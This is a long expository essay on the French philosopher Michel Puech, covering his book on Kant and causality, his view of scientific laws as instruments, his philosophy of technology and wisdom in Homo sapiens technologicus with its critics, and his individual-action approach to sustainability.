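# Michel Puech: from Kant scholarship to the philosophy of technology

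## Kant scholarship, the Sorbonne post and public work

Michel Puech (born 1960) is a French philosopher who began as a specialist on Immanuel Kant and moved to the philosophy of technology, the branch of philosophy that asks what tools, machines and technical systems are and how people live with them. Puech (1990), in *Kant et la causalité*, followed the problem of cause and effect through eighteenth-century German philosophy. Three later books deal with the present: *Homo sapiens technologicus* (2008) with technology and wisdom, *Développement durable : un avenir à faire soi-même* (2010) with sustainability as a matter of personal action, and *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* (2016) with the moral side of everyday devices. Besides his university post at the Sorbonne in Paris, he has taught in engineering and business schools, advised companies and written philosophy books for children.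 (An ophthalmologist and a journalist who writes on photography share his name.)

### Training, posts and public work

Puech had the classical training of a French academic philosopher. He studied at the École normale supérieure de Saint-Cloud, one of the small selective schools that prepared teachers and researchers for state service. He passed the agrégation, the national competitive examination for teaching posts, and completed a doctorat d'État, the long research doctorate that France began to phase out in 1984. These details come from the author note to his 2005 article on scientific laws, *Pour une notion philosophiquement acceptable de loi en théorie de la connaissance*. In 2005 he was teaching philosophy at the University of Paris IV (Paris-Sorbonne), which merged with a science university in 2018 to form Sorbonne Université.

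His rank there was maître de conférences, a permanent teaching and research post below full professor, usually translated "associate professor". *Michel Puech*, an undated profile on the French book-review site Nonfiction, gives that title, and the author note to his 2016 book gives the English equivalent. He still held the rank on 28 May 2024, according to the staff chart of Sciences, Normes, Démocratie (SND, 2024), a research unit run jointly by Sorbonne Université and the CNRS, the French national research organisation. By its own account, SND was formed in 2018 from two earlier teams. It has one group for the philosophy of science and knowledge and another for moral and political philosophy.

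By then Puech was teaching in the second of these fields. Sorbonne Université's *Brochure master Philo politique* for 2024–25 lists him as head of the seminar on environmental ethics and the ethics of technologies, alongside colleagues' seminars in moral and political philosophy. That is the latest academic year for which a dated record places him in the post.

Much of his other work has had an audience outside philosophy departments. By 2005 he had written *La Philosophie en clair* ("Philosophy made clear") for general readers and contributed to two children's series from the publisher Milan, one of them called *Les Goûters philo*, after the snack French children eat when they come home from school. He was also consulting for companies by then. After the 2016 book came out, he wrote a profile for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, in which he describes himself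 as a teacher at the Sorbonne and in engineering and business schools, and as a consultant to firms, which he does not name.

### Kant and the problem of causes

The subject of *Kant et la causalité* depends on an ambiguity in the word "ground" (*Grund*), which eighteenth-century German philosophers used for both reasons and causes. A logical ground is a premise from which a conclusion follows. Anyone who says that a thing is composite but not divisible contradicts himself, because the concept of a composite thing includes divisibility. A real ground brings about something other than itself, as when one ball rolls into another and makes it move. The second ball's motion is a separate fact from the first's, so there is no contradiction in imagining that the second ball stays put. Kant drew this distinction in a 1763 essay on negative magnitudes, where he admitted that he did not understand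 how the existence of one thing could be the reason some other thing exists.

Much of German metaphysics depended on a close link between logic and causation. Christian Wolff (1679–1754), whose system dominated the German universities for decades, tried to derive the principle that everything has a sufficient reason from the principle of contradiction. If he had succeeded, causal connections would have rested on logic, and a metaphysician could have reasoned about the world much as a geometer reasons about triangles. Opponents such as Christian August Crusius denied that the derivation worked.

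David Hume argued for the same gap much more forcefully. He held that reason alone does not supply the connection, because no analysis of the first ball's motion yields the motion of the second. Experience does not supply it either, since an observer sees one event follow another but never a tie between them. A long run of such pairs does not help, because inferring that the next pair will match the earlier ones assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the assumption that needs support. This leaves regular succession in the events and a habit of expectation in the observer.

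In his reply, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant first asks how anyone knows that one event came after another. In *Quelques remarques sur la question de la causalité*, Gryner uses Kant's example of a house to explain the difficulty. A viewer sees the base of the house and then the roof, although both exist at the same time. Gryner then makes the example more favourable to Hume by supposing that this is the only house in the world and that the viewer never looks from the roof down. The perception of the base now always precedes the perception of the roof. A philosopher who can rely only on regular succession seems unable to tell that the two parts of the house coexist.

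Kant's companion example is a ship moving downstream. As with the house, one perception follows another, first of the ship higher up the river and then of the ship lower down. The viewer could have taken in the house in the opposite order, but nobody who watched this ship could have seen it first at the lower point. The viewer cannot tell the two cases apart by the sequence of perceptions, since both have one, or by comparing the perceptions with time itself, which nobody perceives. Kant concludes that the viewer can take the ship's two positions as an event only by taking the later state to follow from earlier circumstances according to a rule. (The upper position need not cause the lower one, since the current and the wind can do that.) On this argument, people need the principle that events have causes in order to observe events at all, so they do not learn it from observing them. By the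 same argument, Hume was already relying on the principle when he took it for granted that we observe one event after another.

Philosophers still dispute whether the argument succeeds. P. F. Strawson objected in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that Kant wrongly infers one necessity from another. Given that the ship moved downstream, the perceptions had to come in that order, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. Kant's defenders answer that Strawson assumes a viewer who already knows that the ship moved, while Kant was asking how the viewer could know that.

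Puech's book is about how Kant got to this position. Vrin published the 526-page work in July 1990 and describes it as a map of the little-known century of German philosophy between Leibniz and Kant. The book covers Wolff's disciples, the anti-Wolffians, the Newtonians, the eclectics and the sceptics. Puech finds a larger conflict behind their quarrels, between the new physics of Galileo and Newton and a German metaphysics inherited from the rationalist systems of the previous century. He traces this conflict through the problem of causality, because both sides had to explain what it is for one thing to bring about another. He defines the problem by analysing what he calls "natural ontology", a term he used again in 2005 for the picture of reality that people attach to the notion of a law.

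Puech follows the thread to a crisis of metaphysics in Germany and, within that crisis, to Kant's first idea of the transcendental, an inquiry into the conditions that make knowledge of objects possible. He looks for this idea in the works Kant published before the *Critique* and in his unpublished private notes (*Reflexionen*) and lectures (*Vorlesungen*). Kant published very little in the decade before 1781, so anyone studying his thinking in those years has to use his papers. The last part of the study follows the passage from the first idea to the finished system of 1781. Puech gives far more room to the German debate over physics and metaphysics in Kant's time than textbooks do, which usually present Kant as answering Hume alone.

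Both philosophers and historians of the Enlightenment read the book. Rosemann (1991) reviewed it in *Michel Puech, Kant et la causalité* for the *Revue philosophique de Louvain*, and Besse (1992) reviewed it in *Michel Puech : Kant et la causalité* for *Dix-Huitième Siècle*, a journal of eighteenth-century studies. Puech was still reviewing work on Kant in 1993. CEESP's *Michel Puech*, a page in an online repository, lists his reviews of C. Thomas Powell's book on Kant's theory of self-consciousness and Robert Hahn's *Kant's Newtonian Revolution in Philosophy*.

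### The 2005 article: laws as things people use

Twelve years after those reviews, Puech returned to the question of necessity, this time arguing his own view and siding with Hume, in an article for an issue of *Le Portique* on law. In it he asks what the word "law" can mean in science, beginning with its earlier legal meaning. He asks what would happen to objects that "obey" the laws of nature if they disobeyed, and what "necessarily" adds to the claim that they obey.

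According to the regularity theory, a law states how things of a certain kind always behave. According to the necessity theory, a law states how they must behave, and the regularity follows from that necessity. Puech regards the necessity theory as a step back from Hume. He can find no meaning of "necessary" that is useful in the theory of knowledge, so he starts from facts, by which he means what is the case, in particular where people have explicitly agreed on it. He also weakens the regularity theory by accepting laws that do not hold universally. He counts "51 per cent of x have property p" as a law, and thinks such a statement may be very valuable in medicine or palaeontology. He leaves logic and mathematics out of the discussion because he holds that these sciences construct their own objects, a point he credits to Kant.

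What is left is a statement, explicit and complete, that belongs to a wider theory and that people use to get from one description of a system to another. Coulomb's law for the force between two electric charges is one of his examples:

F = k · q · q′ / d²

Coulomb's law takes two charges (q and q′), the distance between them (d) and a constant (k), and gives the force. Puech therefore calls a law a data processor. In his view, using the formula does not commit anyone to the real existence of point charges. He also denies that there are laws of nature at all. He argues that a law is a statement, and that nature contains no statements unless it is a book. Descartes could speak of laws of nature because he believed that God issued them.

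This last argument begs the question by assuming that a law is nothing but a statement. Fred Dretske and David Armstrong, both of whom Puech cites, deny this. They hold that a law is a relation between universal properties, and that the sentence in the physics textbook only reports it.

Puech's examples are more persuasive. A wholesaler's staff pack cauliflowers ten to a crate and stack the crates ten to a pallet. When a customer orders 242, the wholesaler loads two pallets and four crates and puts the last two cauliflowers in a plastic bag. The customer unpacks them and finds 242. The laws of arithmetic and the wholesaler's packing rules have worked, but people did all the work, and nobody is tempted to say that the cauliflowers respected these laws or contained them. In another example, Puech sets a heavy vase on a small three-legged table. He relies on a rough model of weights and forces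 but feels no obligation to believe that vectors run up the table's legs. He is committed to the model's being good enough to act on, and he is responsible if the table collapses.

For the same reason, an engineer building a bridge leaves out general relativity. The theory applies to bridges, as it does to vases, but the job does not require it. Puech sides with the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who argued that the laws of physics "lie" if we read them as literal truths. When a law breaks down, he prefers to say that it has turned out inapplicable in those circumstances, not that it has become false.

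Puech anticipates the objection that the laws work because something in nature corresponds to them, and answers with Wittgenstein's maxim that meaning is use. The cauliflower example makes this answer look easier to defend than it is, because any objects that can be counted and packed would have served as well. Electric charges are a harder case, because the force between them falls off with the square of the distance, not the cube, and that doesn't depend on any human purpose. Towards the end of the article, Puech says that a law is applicable because of its power to describe. This comes close to conceding the objection, because a successful description has to fit something.

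Puech brings Kant into the argument at one point, where he writes that since the Enlightenment people have understood laws within a "transcendental framework", a general commitment about how reality must be that gives each law its apparent authority. He refers the reader to *Kant et la causalité* and makes clear that he contests the framework. His historical study had thus explained to him where the idea came from, and he now wanted to do without it. However, he does not discuss Kant's examples of the house and the ship, which a Kantian would raise against him. People can agree on what happened first only if they can already put events in order, and Kant claimed that they cannot do this without the kind of rule that Puech discards.

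The author note printed with the article shows that Puech had begun to move towards technology, though the article is not about it. According to the note, he was first a Kant specialist, then developed his teaching and research towards the philosophy of science and "more particularly" towards technology, in connection with his consulting for companies. The note doesn't explain the change beyond that connection. Nonfiction describes it as a gradual specialisation in the critical analysis of modernity, with the ethics of sustainability following later. Since Puech was still reviewing books on Kant in 1993, the change probably came in the twelve years between then and the article. The article suggests that the intellectual distance was short, since Puech already treats a scientific law as an instrument and cares more about what a person does with it, and answers for, than about what it is made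 of.

His later publications are also on the philosophy of technology. The partial bibliography in sdvig press' *Michel Puech* lists an article on "slow catastrophes" (2009), a joint contribution to the journal *Philosophy & Technology* (2014) and a chapter called "Wisdom in the technosphere" (2018). The technosphere is the whole environment of artifacts and technical systems in which people now live.

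### A field without chairs

Puech was moving into a field that hardly existed as an academic speciality in France. In *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, the introduction to the volume that contains his chapter, Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude-Vincent (2018) report that until shortly before they wrote, France had had no university chairs or journals in the subject, while Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had both. A French society for the philosophy of technology dated from the early 1990s but had been more or less dormant for ten years. Gilbert Simondon had published a major book on technical objects in 1958, but for decades architects, designers and engineers knew his work better than philosophers did. Jacques Ellul, the best-known French critic of the technological society, was more famous in the United States than in France.

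Loeve and colleagues' explanation is partly linguistic. In French, *technologie* long meant the study of techniques, as biology is the study of living things, and the standard philosophical dictionary defined it as the theory or philosophy of techniques, so "philosophy of technology" was close to a redundancy. They add that French thinkers from Henri Bergson onwards saw technology as bound up with life, science and politics, and so did not treat it as a separate domain. By 2018 there were signs of change. Compiègne and Lyon had new chairs, and the agrégation in philosophy, the examination Puech had passed as a young man, included "work, technologies, production" among its set topics.

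In this small community, Puech is one of the writers on ethics. Much official ethics of technology tries to foresee and assess the consequences of an innovation. Loeve and colleagues contrast this with Puech's question of what a flourishing human life could be in a technological environment. They also connect *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* with postphenomenology, a mainly American and Dutch school that studies how devices shape what people perceive and do. Puech wrote that book in English for a New York publisher, and in his profile for The Conversation he presents himself as an active member of a global academic community.

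## Technology and wisdom in Homo sapiens technologicus

Puech set out his view of how to live well in a technological environment in *Homo sapiens technologicus*, a book of more than 400 pages that Le Pommier published in Paris in 2008. The subtitle describes the book as a philosophy of contemporary technology and a philosophy of contemporary wisdom, and Puech treats the two as one subject. The title, which he shortens to "technosapiens", is his name for human beings whose way of life technology has shaped, a group that includes nearly everyone today. *Sapiens* is Latin for "wise", and Puech's complaint is, in effect, that people are not yet wise.

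### From tools to a form of life

Puech argues that technology has become a form of life, Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared ways of acting within which words and rules make sense. In his view, technology no longer fits the common picture of a stock of tools, which serve purposes their users already have and can be put down afterwards.

The mobile phone illustrates the difference. Friends who planned to meet in town used to fix a time and a place. Now they agree to call each other when they arrive. Someone who gives up their phone cannot simply return to the old arrangement, because everyone else has dropped it. The phone was at first a tool for making calls, but it has changed how people make plans, including people who don't own one. Puech still described technology as a form of life in his 2016 book.

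If Puech is right, it makes little sense to be for or against technology as a whole. Technophobes see it as an alien power that has invaded human life, and technophiles see it as a force that will solve human problems if people let it. Both judge technology as if from outside, although nobody lives outside it. A speaker cannot sensibly be against language but can stop telling lies, and Puech wants people to make the same kind of distinction in their dealings with machines. He kept to this position in *Wisdom in the technosphere* (2018), where he finds both opportunities for human flourishing and threats of "dereliction" in contemporary technology. He calls the technosphere a "sapiential challenge", meaning one that calls for wisdom.

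### Knowledge and power without wisdom

Puech argues that modern societies pursued knowledge, and the power over things that comes with it, but let wisdom lapse. Wisdom, for him, is a practised skill of living and acting well, which anyone can acquire. A society can store knowledge in libraries and leave it to specialists, but each person has to exercise patience and good sense themselves.

Puech makes a similar complaint in *What's Wrong With Science?*, his review of the British philosopher Nicholas Maxwell's book of the same title, first published in 1976 and reissued in 2009. Maxwell argued that scientists take great care in acquiring knowledge but neglect how people understand, value and use it in their lives. Puech adds that philosophy teachers carefully distinguish the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which the scientist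 shows that the idea is sound. But they leave out the context of use, as though science only had to produce statements and prove them.

Maxwell and Puech disagree about the remedy. Maxwell wants to reform science and the university, and campaigns for this through the association Friends of Wisdom. Puech doubts that wisdom lends itself to campaigning, and thinks that a polemic against academic knowledge is the wrong way to express it. In *Homo sapiens technologicus* he gives the task to individuals, who are to practise wisdom among the artifacts they already live with rather than return to a simpler age. The title of Sharon's (2013) piece on the book, *A return to wisdom via our technological relation to the world*, reflects this approach.

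The historical claim is too sweeping. It is hard to show that people were wiser before modern science, because they had far less power to misuse and because doctors and engineers have developed demanding habits of care along with their techniques. But Puech needs to claim only that power has grown faster than people's skill in living with it, and that more knowledge will not close the gap.

### Why Puech thinks politics is obsolete

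Puech titles one part of *Homo sapiens technologicus* "Désuétude de la politique". French lawyers use *désuétude* for the lapse of a law that nobody applies any more. In his view, elections and parliaments carry on but are no longer the main means by which people change how they live, so he does not turn to laws and regulators as many writers would.

To explain how change could happen otherwise, Puech refers to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how large social patterns arise from the small choices of people reacting to one another. In the best-known model in Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), two kinds of coin on a board represent two groups of residents. Residents move if fewer than roughly a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. None of them wants a segregated town, but after a few rounds of moves the coins form separate clusters.

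If small choices can produce such a large and unwelcome result, they might also produce a good one. Puech has in mind people who act with a sense of belonging to an implicit collective, each knowing that many strangers face the same choice. Schelling's residents, by contrast, see only their own neighbours, and none of them intends the pattern that forms on the board.

Whether individual choices produce a collective change depends on details that no individual can see. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in an article from the same year as Schelling's book, imagined a hundred people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no example to follow, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. In this crowd everybody ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one example needs two instead, the first rioter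 breaks a window and nobody follows. Similarly, someone who leaves a social network on principle may start a general departure or leave alone, and the other users' opinions could be almost identical in both cases.

Schelling also discussed a case that is more awkward for Puech. Professional ice hockey players long went without helmets, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player without a helmet could see a little better and looked tougher, so no one wanted to be the first to put one on. The players understood this problem and knew that the others faced it too, but understanding it did not solve it. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979. People in this situation need a common rule and someone to enforce it, which is much of what politics provides.

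Puech's second reason for not focusing on parliaments comes from his account of power. He argues that power can work upwards as well as downwards through repression, as people usually picture it, because those at the top of a hierarchy depend on the consent of individuals, who can withdraw it. He places himself in the American tradition of civil disobedience. Its founding figure, Henry David Thoreau, refused to pay his poll tax to a government that tolerated slavery and was at war with Mexico. He spent a night in jail in 1846 and defended his refusal in an essay in 1849. Thoreau withdrew his own support without founding a party or seeking office, and argued that if all just people withdrew theirs, the state would give up slavery and war rather than keep them all in prison.

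The idea also applies to technology. A company has no police to make people use its website, so its power over them depends on their continuing to log in. Puech calls small everyday choices, such as not joining the site, microactions, and he regards them as ethically significant.

The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 is a fair test of how much withdrawn consent can achieve. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the passengers, stayed off the city's segregated buses for more than a year. Each refusal was the kind of small, personal act Puech favors, and together they cost the bus company much of its income. But the boycotters also had an association to lead them, regular mass meetings and a car pool to get people to work, and the segregation ended when the federal courts ruled against it. Individual refusal was a real source of power, and it worked through politics and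 law, whereas Puech's claim that politics is obsolete requires it to work largely without them.

### The 2014 symposium

In 2014 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a symposium on the book, with a reply by Puech. The contributors, who included Gert Goeminne, Tamar Sharon and Yoni Van Den Eede, consulted Puech when translating the passages they quoted. Goeminne (2013), in *Experimentation in Technological Wisdom*, recalls meeting Puech at a workshop at Roskilde University in Denmark in 2008. Goeminne had already read Bruno Latour, Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, but had never heard of Puech.

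Goeminne asks in his subtitle whether the political can "be Kept off the Practice Ground". He had already offered a rival view in 2011, when he used the notion of forms of life, Puech's starting point, to propose a "politics of the imaginable" concerned with what people do together with things. This notion can lead to politics because, if technology shapes the ways of living that people can imagine, whoever arranges the technology influences their choices before they make them. A commuter in a suburb without buses or pavements has little opportunity to be wise about driving, but the residents can act politically by asking the council for a bus. Councils do sometimes follow habits, as Puech might answer, and run buses where people have already shown that they will ride, but residents can't form the habit of riding a bus before there is one.

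The question was still open a year later, when Puech (2015) suggested in *A Non-confrontational Art of Living in the Technosphere and Infosphere* that non-confrontation could change how the humanities assess technologies. Non-confrontation means withdrawing from a harmful technology, or living differently without fighting it. Swierstra (2015) found the proposal original and thought-provoking, but asked what exactly the problem was and what would count as confrontation. He also asked how such an art of living relates to political technology assessment, which judges what an innovation may do to a society and what to do about it. On this point the critics have the better case, and Schelling's example of the hockey players supports it.

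Another objection in the symposium, to Puech's use of American ideas, was framed in terms of *allodoxia*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's word for the misunderstandings that arise when ideas travel from one country's intellectual life to another's. On this account, civil disobedience grew out of self-reliance, the ideal of acting on one's own judgement without delegating what matters to institutions. Americans needed self-reliance at first because they had no state structures to rely on. Today, according to the objection, the same ideal amounts to neoliberal individualism and resembles Margaret Thatcher's view that there is no such thing as society.

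The history in this objection is doubtful. Thoreau lived under a state that could tax and jail him, and he was protesting against things that governments did. The idea that power rests on consent was also available to a French philosopher without going to America. Étienne de La Boétie had argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant falls as soon as his subjects stop serving him, and Emerson, Thoreau's friend and mentor, named a poem after him. The worry about present-day effects is stronger. A government or company that wants to avoid regulation can readily agree that everything depends on personal responsibility, and Puech's argument gives it no reason to stop.

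The symposium also included an attack on the kind of self that Puech's remedy presupposes. *Homo sapiens technologicus* never mentions gender, so one contributor deliberately called its central figure "he". The contributor took the omission as a sign that Puech had in mind the autonomous man of liberal philosophy, and cited Puech's discussion of *le grand homme*, the great man. According to the feminist and postcolonial writers on whom this criticism draws, such a man believes that his mind is transparent to him and his reason constant, and he defines himself at the expense of others.

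Puech replied that he had used masculine pronouns because consistently using feminine ones would have looked strongly ideological to French readers in 2008, and so would have been counterproductive. That may well be true, but the objection was about whose life the book describes, not about grammar. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household appliances saved American housewives much drudgery but little time, because standards of cleanliness rose and jobs that husbands, children or servants had once done fell to the wife. Anyone who wants to explain how to live wisely with household appliances therefore has to consider who does the housework.

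It is less clear that Puech assumes an autonomous self. He starts from the claim that artifacts help make people who they are, so he can hardly believe that people make themselves from nothing. One contributor to the symposium compared him to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that people work out an authentic identity against the background of their community's moral ideas. On this reading, life among artifacts plays a similar part for Puech. His remedy raises a difficulty, however, because it asks people to stand back from the artifacts that formed them. His critics complained that he often seems to write as a detached spectator of people who are entangled with their devices and find reflection and ethical action a heavy burden. They also objected to his fondness for chiasmus, which repeats a statement with its parts reversed (as in "eat to live, don't live to eat"), because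 he sometimes seemed to them to use it in place of an argument.

Puech's use of Michel Foucault raises the same difficulty. In his last years Foucault studied what he called techniques of the self, the exercises by which Greeks and Romans worked on their own conduct. Seneca, for example, went over his day every evening and asked himself where he had gone wrong. Puech, who regards wisdom as a practice, cites this work. The objection was that he had taken the exercises out of their setting. In Foucault's view, people always work on themselves amid relations of power that press them into being a certain kind of person, and their freedom consists partly in resisting that pressure.

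This is correct as a reading of Foucault. He describes free Greek men who practised self-mastery partly to show that they were fit to govern a household and a city, so the exercises were political from the start. Puech can still recommend them without Foucault's theory, since anyone can learn the evening review directly from Seneca. But he then needs another account of the pressures on the person who practises them. For example, someone who resolves in the evening to use a phone app less has only that resolution to help them resist designers who may have spent years learning how to hold users' attention.

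The last objection was that the freedom to live wisely with technology is worth little to people who cannot obtain the technology. The contributor who raised it used against Puech a 1979 argument by the Conservative politician Keith Joseph and Jonathan Sumption, later a judge, that poverty is not a lack of freedom. By their reasoning, someone who cannot afford to dine at the Peninsula, a luxury hotel, is still free to dine there. Puech replied with statistics on computers and internet-enabled devices. He granted that Africa lagged behind, but added that mobile and shared access to the web seemed to be growing fast.

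He was right about the trend. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 16 per cent of Africans and 75 per cent of Europeans were online in 2013. By 2024 its figures were 38 and 91 per cent. The gap in percentage points had hardly narrowed, however, and the reply deals only with access to technology. Puech's reply also cites Jonathan Zittrain, an American law professor, whose idea of "generativity" he calls fascinating. A generative technology lets ordinary users build things its makers never planned, as the personal computer did. That would give individuals the power to remake technology as well as to refuse it. But Zittrain introduced the idea to warn that companies were replacing such machines with locked devices that they controlled.

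Refusing a technology has consequences, and they are most severe for people with the least money. A well-paid professor can decline to carry a smartphone and seem charmingly independent, but a courier whose employer assigns shifts through an app would lose those shifts by refusing to use it.

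## Sustainability as a matter of personal action

Two years after *Homo sapiens technologicus*, Puech turned to the damage that industrial societies do to the planet. *Le développement durable* (2010) appeared in a series called Mélétè, after the Greek word for practice or exercise. Puech translates its subtitle, *un avenir à faire soi-même*, as "a do-it-yourself future". He argues that a sustainable society will come about when people change how they live, and that governments cannot do this for them. He also made the case in English in *Sustainability Means Ethics and This Is a Cultural Revolution*, a conference paper whose abstract (2010) presents its conclusions as those of the book.

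### Lasting and bearable

"Sustainable development" has two French translations, of which officials and companies mostly use *développement durable* ("lasting development"). The idea became famous in 1987, when a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland defined it as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. In *Changer les comportements*, an interview with the magazine *Esprit*, Zaccai (2009) connects the idea with the UN's search during the 1980s for new formulas for development.

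Puech keeps the official phrase in his title but prefers *soutenable*, the other French translation of "sustainable". Its first meaning is what the environment can bear. A river, for example, can break down a certain amount of sewage, but beyond that the water runs short of oxygen and the fish die. Exceeding this limit is also unsustainable for the people on the river's banks, because they need the river. Puech extends the definition to non-living things such as raw materials, the atmosphere and the climate.

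In Puech's second, ethical sense, a way of life is sustainable if a person or group can justify it, just as French speakers call a thesis *soutenable* if someone can defend it. He writes in the English paper that present lifestyles will not last and do not meet the requirements of human dignity. These failings are separate, since a rich society might keep up its consumption for centuries and still be unable to justify it.

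Puech objects to official sustainable development mainly because he sees it as a rescue that institutions hand down from above, and he wants citizens to start one from below. In his view, world politics has many competent studies to draw on, but governments act on only a symbolic 1 per cent of them. He thinks people can do something today through microactions.

### The argument from failure

The English paper gives two main examples of institutional failure. One is the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, which followed years of preparation but produced no binding treaty. The other is the Grenelle de l'environnement, a French programme of negotiations between the state, business, unions and environmental groups, which in Puech's view "boiled down to nothing". By an institution he means any collective body whose power and interests regularly prevail over those of its members, so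 the term includes large companies and campaigning organisations.

Puech explains the failures of sustainability policy using the work of Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist who studied the collapse of ancient societies. Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials and the taxes to pay them. Each addition brings less benefit than the one before, until a society that spends heavily on its own organisation can no longer absorb a shock. Puech thinks sustainability policy has reached the stage where additional organisation achieves less and less.

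Puech's evidence is weaker than it looks because of how he selects it. His observation that current sustainability problems resist institutional treatment is nearly true by definition, since a problem that institutions have solved is no longer current. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments also took lead out of petrol. Even the Grenelle led to strict energy standards for new buildings.

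### Three kinds of change

Puech calls sustainability a third revolution, after the invention of farming and the rise of industry. He compares the horse with the steam engine to show what industry changed. A horse eats plants and fertilises them with its dung, and its body can warm the people who keep it. A steam engine, whose power people measured in horsepower, burns fuel without helping to replenish it. Puech wants an economy built on cycles like the horse's instead of endless growth.

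Puech also expects people's ambitions to reverse. A family that once strove to afford a second car would try to manage with one. A cyclist waiting at a red light would look down on the driver of a big car. Thinking of future generations might mean having few children or none.

In *Le développement durable*, Puech lists three kinds of change that people may have in mind when they call for sustainability:

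- (a) An economic change would adapt the present economy by managing natural resources differently and making prices include ecological damage. Puech notes that it would leave out social damage.
- (b) A cultural revolution would change how individuals and groups live, produce and consume, so that they leave industrialism behind.
- (c) A revolution in political institutions would change the regulated market economy and the democratic system tied to it.

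Puech chooses the cultural revolution and regards the other two as obstacles to it. He argues that people who want the economic change are looking for the smallest adjustment that will let them avoid a deeper one, and that people who want the political revolution are using the wish for sustainability to advance a cause they already had. He thinks his own option works differently, because people would begin by changing themselves and the groups they form, without waiting for a new system, but he does not think it is milder.

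These arguments are mostly about motives. A minister may introduce a pollution charge to spare voters any deeper change, and the charge may still reduce pollution. To show that economic measures are obstacles, Puech would need evidence that they weaken people's sense of responsibility, and some such evidence exists. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported on day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. A fuel tax could have the same effect on a driver who had felt guilty about driving. But the fine in Haifa was small, and a driver who feels no guilt may still drive less if the price is high.

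### Changing oneself and changing the world

Puech's cultural revolution involves working with other people. He borrows from the Indian economist Amartya Sen, who defines development as expanding the real freedoms that people enjoy. A girl who can read and see a doctor has more of these freedoms than one who cannot, whatever the national income. Puech concludes that development should begin with particular people in particular places, who form small networks for education, health care or honest local trade and then "recruit" institutions to support them. Sen gave institutions a larger role, arguing, for example, that democratic elections and a free press prevent famines because a government that must face voters and journalists has a strong incentive to keep people from starving.

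Puech takes from Emerson and Thoreau the idea that people who change themselves bring about changes in the world that they could not have forced on it. He quotes Thoreau's journal: "The true reform can be undertaken any morning before unbarring our doors." Gandhi is his main example of such reform on a large scale. Puech uses Gandhi's terms *satyagraha*, uncompromising passive resistance that grows out of a personal striving for truth, and *swadeshi*, the pursuit of economic independence through what people make and buy. Indians practised *swadeshi* when they spun their own cotton and refused British cloth.

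Puech says that Gandhi owed the principles of his action to Thoreau. Gandhi denied in 1935 that he got the idea of civil disobedience from Thoreau, since his campaign in South Africa was well under way before he read Thoreau's essay. Gandhi's hand-spinning is a more useful example for Puech, because it was a microaction that millions of people could perform at home. But Gandhi relied on the Indian National Congress as well as on conscience, and for a time in the 1920s the Congress required its members to supply a quota of hand-spun yarn.

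Puech takes the claim about individuals furthest when he discusses ecological disasters in places such as Brazil and Uzbekistan. He first blames weak, corrupt states and very unequal societies, and then says that the situation rests on individual behaviour and not on external causes. This is hard to accept for Uzbekistan. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up over the following decades. The cotton workers could not have prevented this by changing their own behaviour. Puech lists violence, propaganda and neglected education among the things that prevent people from developing a self of their own, but governments are largely responsible for these.

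The loss of the Aral Sea was a slow catastrophe. Puech used the phrase as the title of an article, "Les catastrophes lentes", in a 2009 issue of *Le Portique* on catastrophe. In the same issue, the physicist Aurélien Barrau (2009) asked in *Catastrophe* whether the word names a concept in contemporary physics.

### No bet on future inventions

Puech also refuses to rely on technology that does not exist yet. For example, he says the nuclear industry justified building reactors with the idea that later generations would learn to manage waste that nobody could yet manage or properly store. He sees the same reasoning in plans that leave energy and climate problems to future inventions. Such plans can look vigorous because they call for large investments, but he thinks their purpose is to let people go on producing and consuming as before.

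He proposes instead to use what is available. He cites a 1991 study from the Worldwatch Institute, an American environmental research group, according to which the technical means for an ecologically sound economy already existed. Most are undramatic. People can waste less energy, give up unnecessary uses of it, own fewer cars and live in more compact towns, where homes need less heating and journeys are shorter. Puech also approves of a 2008 study of biodiversity because its proposals did not depend on institutions and it led him to ask what people could create from what they managed to save. He does not want sustainability to be a matter of guilt and enforced self-denial.

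Refusing to bet on a future invention is a sound rule for deciding what to do now. If the invention never arrives, people who insulated their homes will have lost little, while people who waited will have used up the time they had to act. But the rule doesn't imply that investing in new technology is a way of avoiding change. Puech cites the American environmental consultants Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger as allies on self-reliance, but in the same 2007 book they called for very large public investment in clean energy.

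Techniques can "already exist" and still be expensive, as solar panels were when Puech wrote, decades after their invention. Their price fell by about nine-tenths in the following ten years, largely because governments subsidised their use and Chinese factories made them in enormous numbers. Puech was right that the technique existed and that the task was to use it on a large scale, but householders acting alone would have had trouble bringing the price down.

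Puech's case for combining efficiency with restraint is stronger. The English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheaper. Drivers with more fuel-efficient cars may likewise drive more, unless they have also decided to limit their driving.

### Petrol at 99.9 per cent tax

Puech sums up his case against waiting for institutions with the example of petrol. He writes that people should not wait for technocrats to work out an "ecological" price for it, with 99.9 per cent tax, before they stop using too much.

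The figure of 99.9 per cent is a joke. If tax made up that share of the price and the petrol itself cost 50 cents, a litre would cost €500. Burning a litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so an ecological tax of €100 a tonne would add only 23 cents. The carbon tax that the French government proposed in 2009, at €17 a tonne, would have added about four cents. The Constitutional Council struck it down that December because it exempted too many polluters, and the government abandoned it in March 2010, a month before Puech's book came out.

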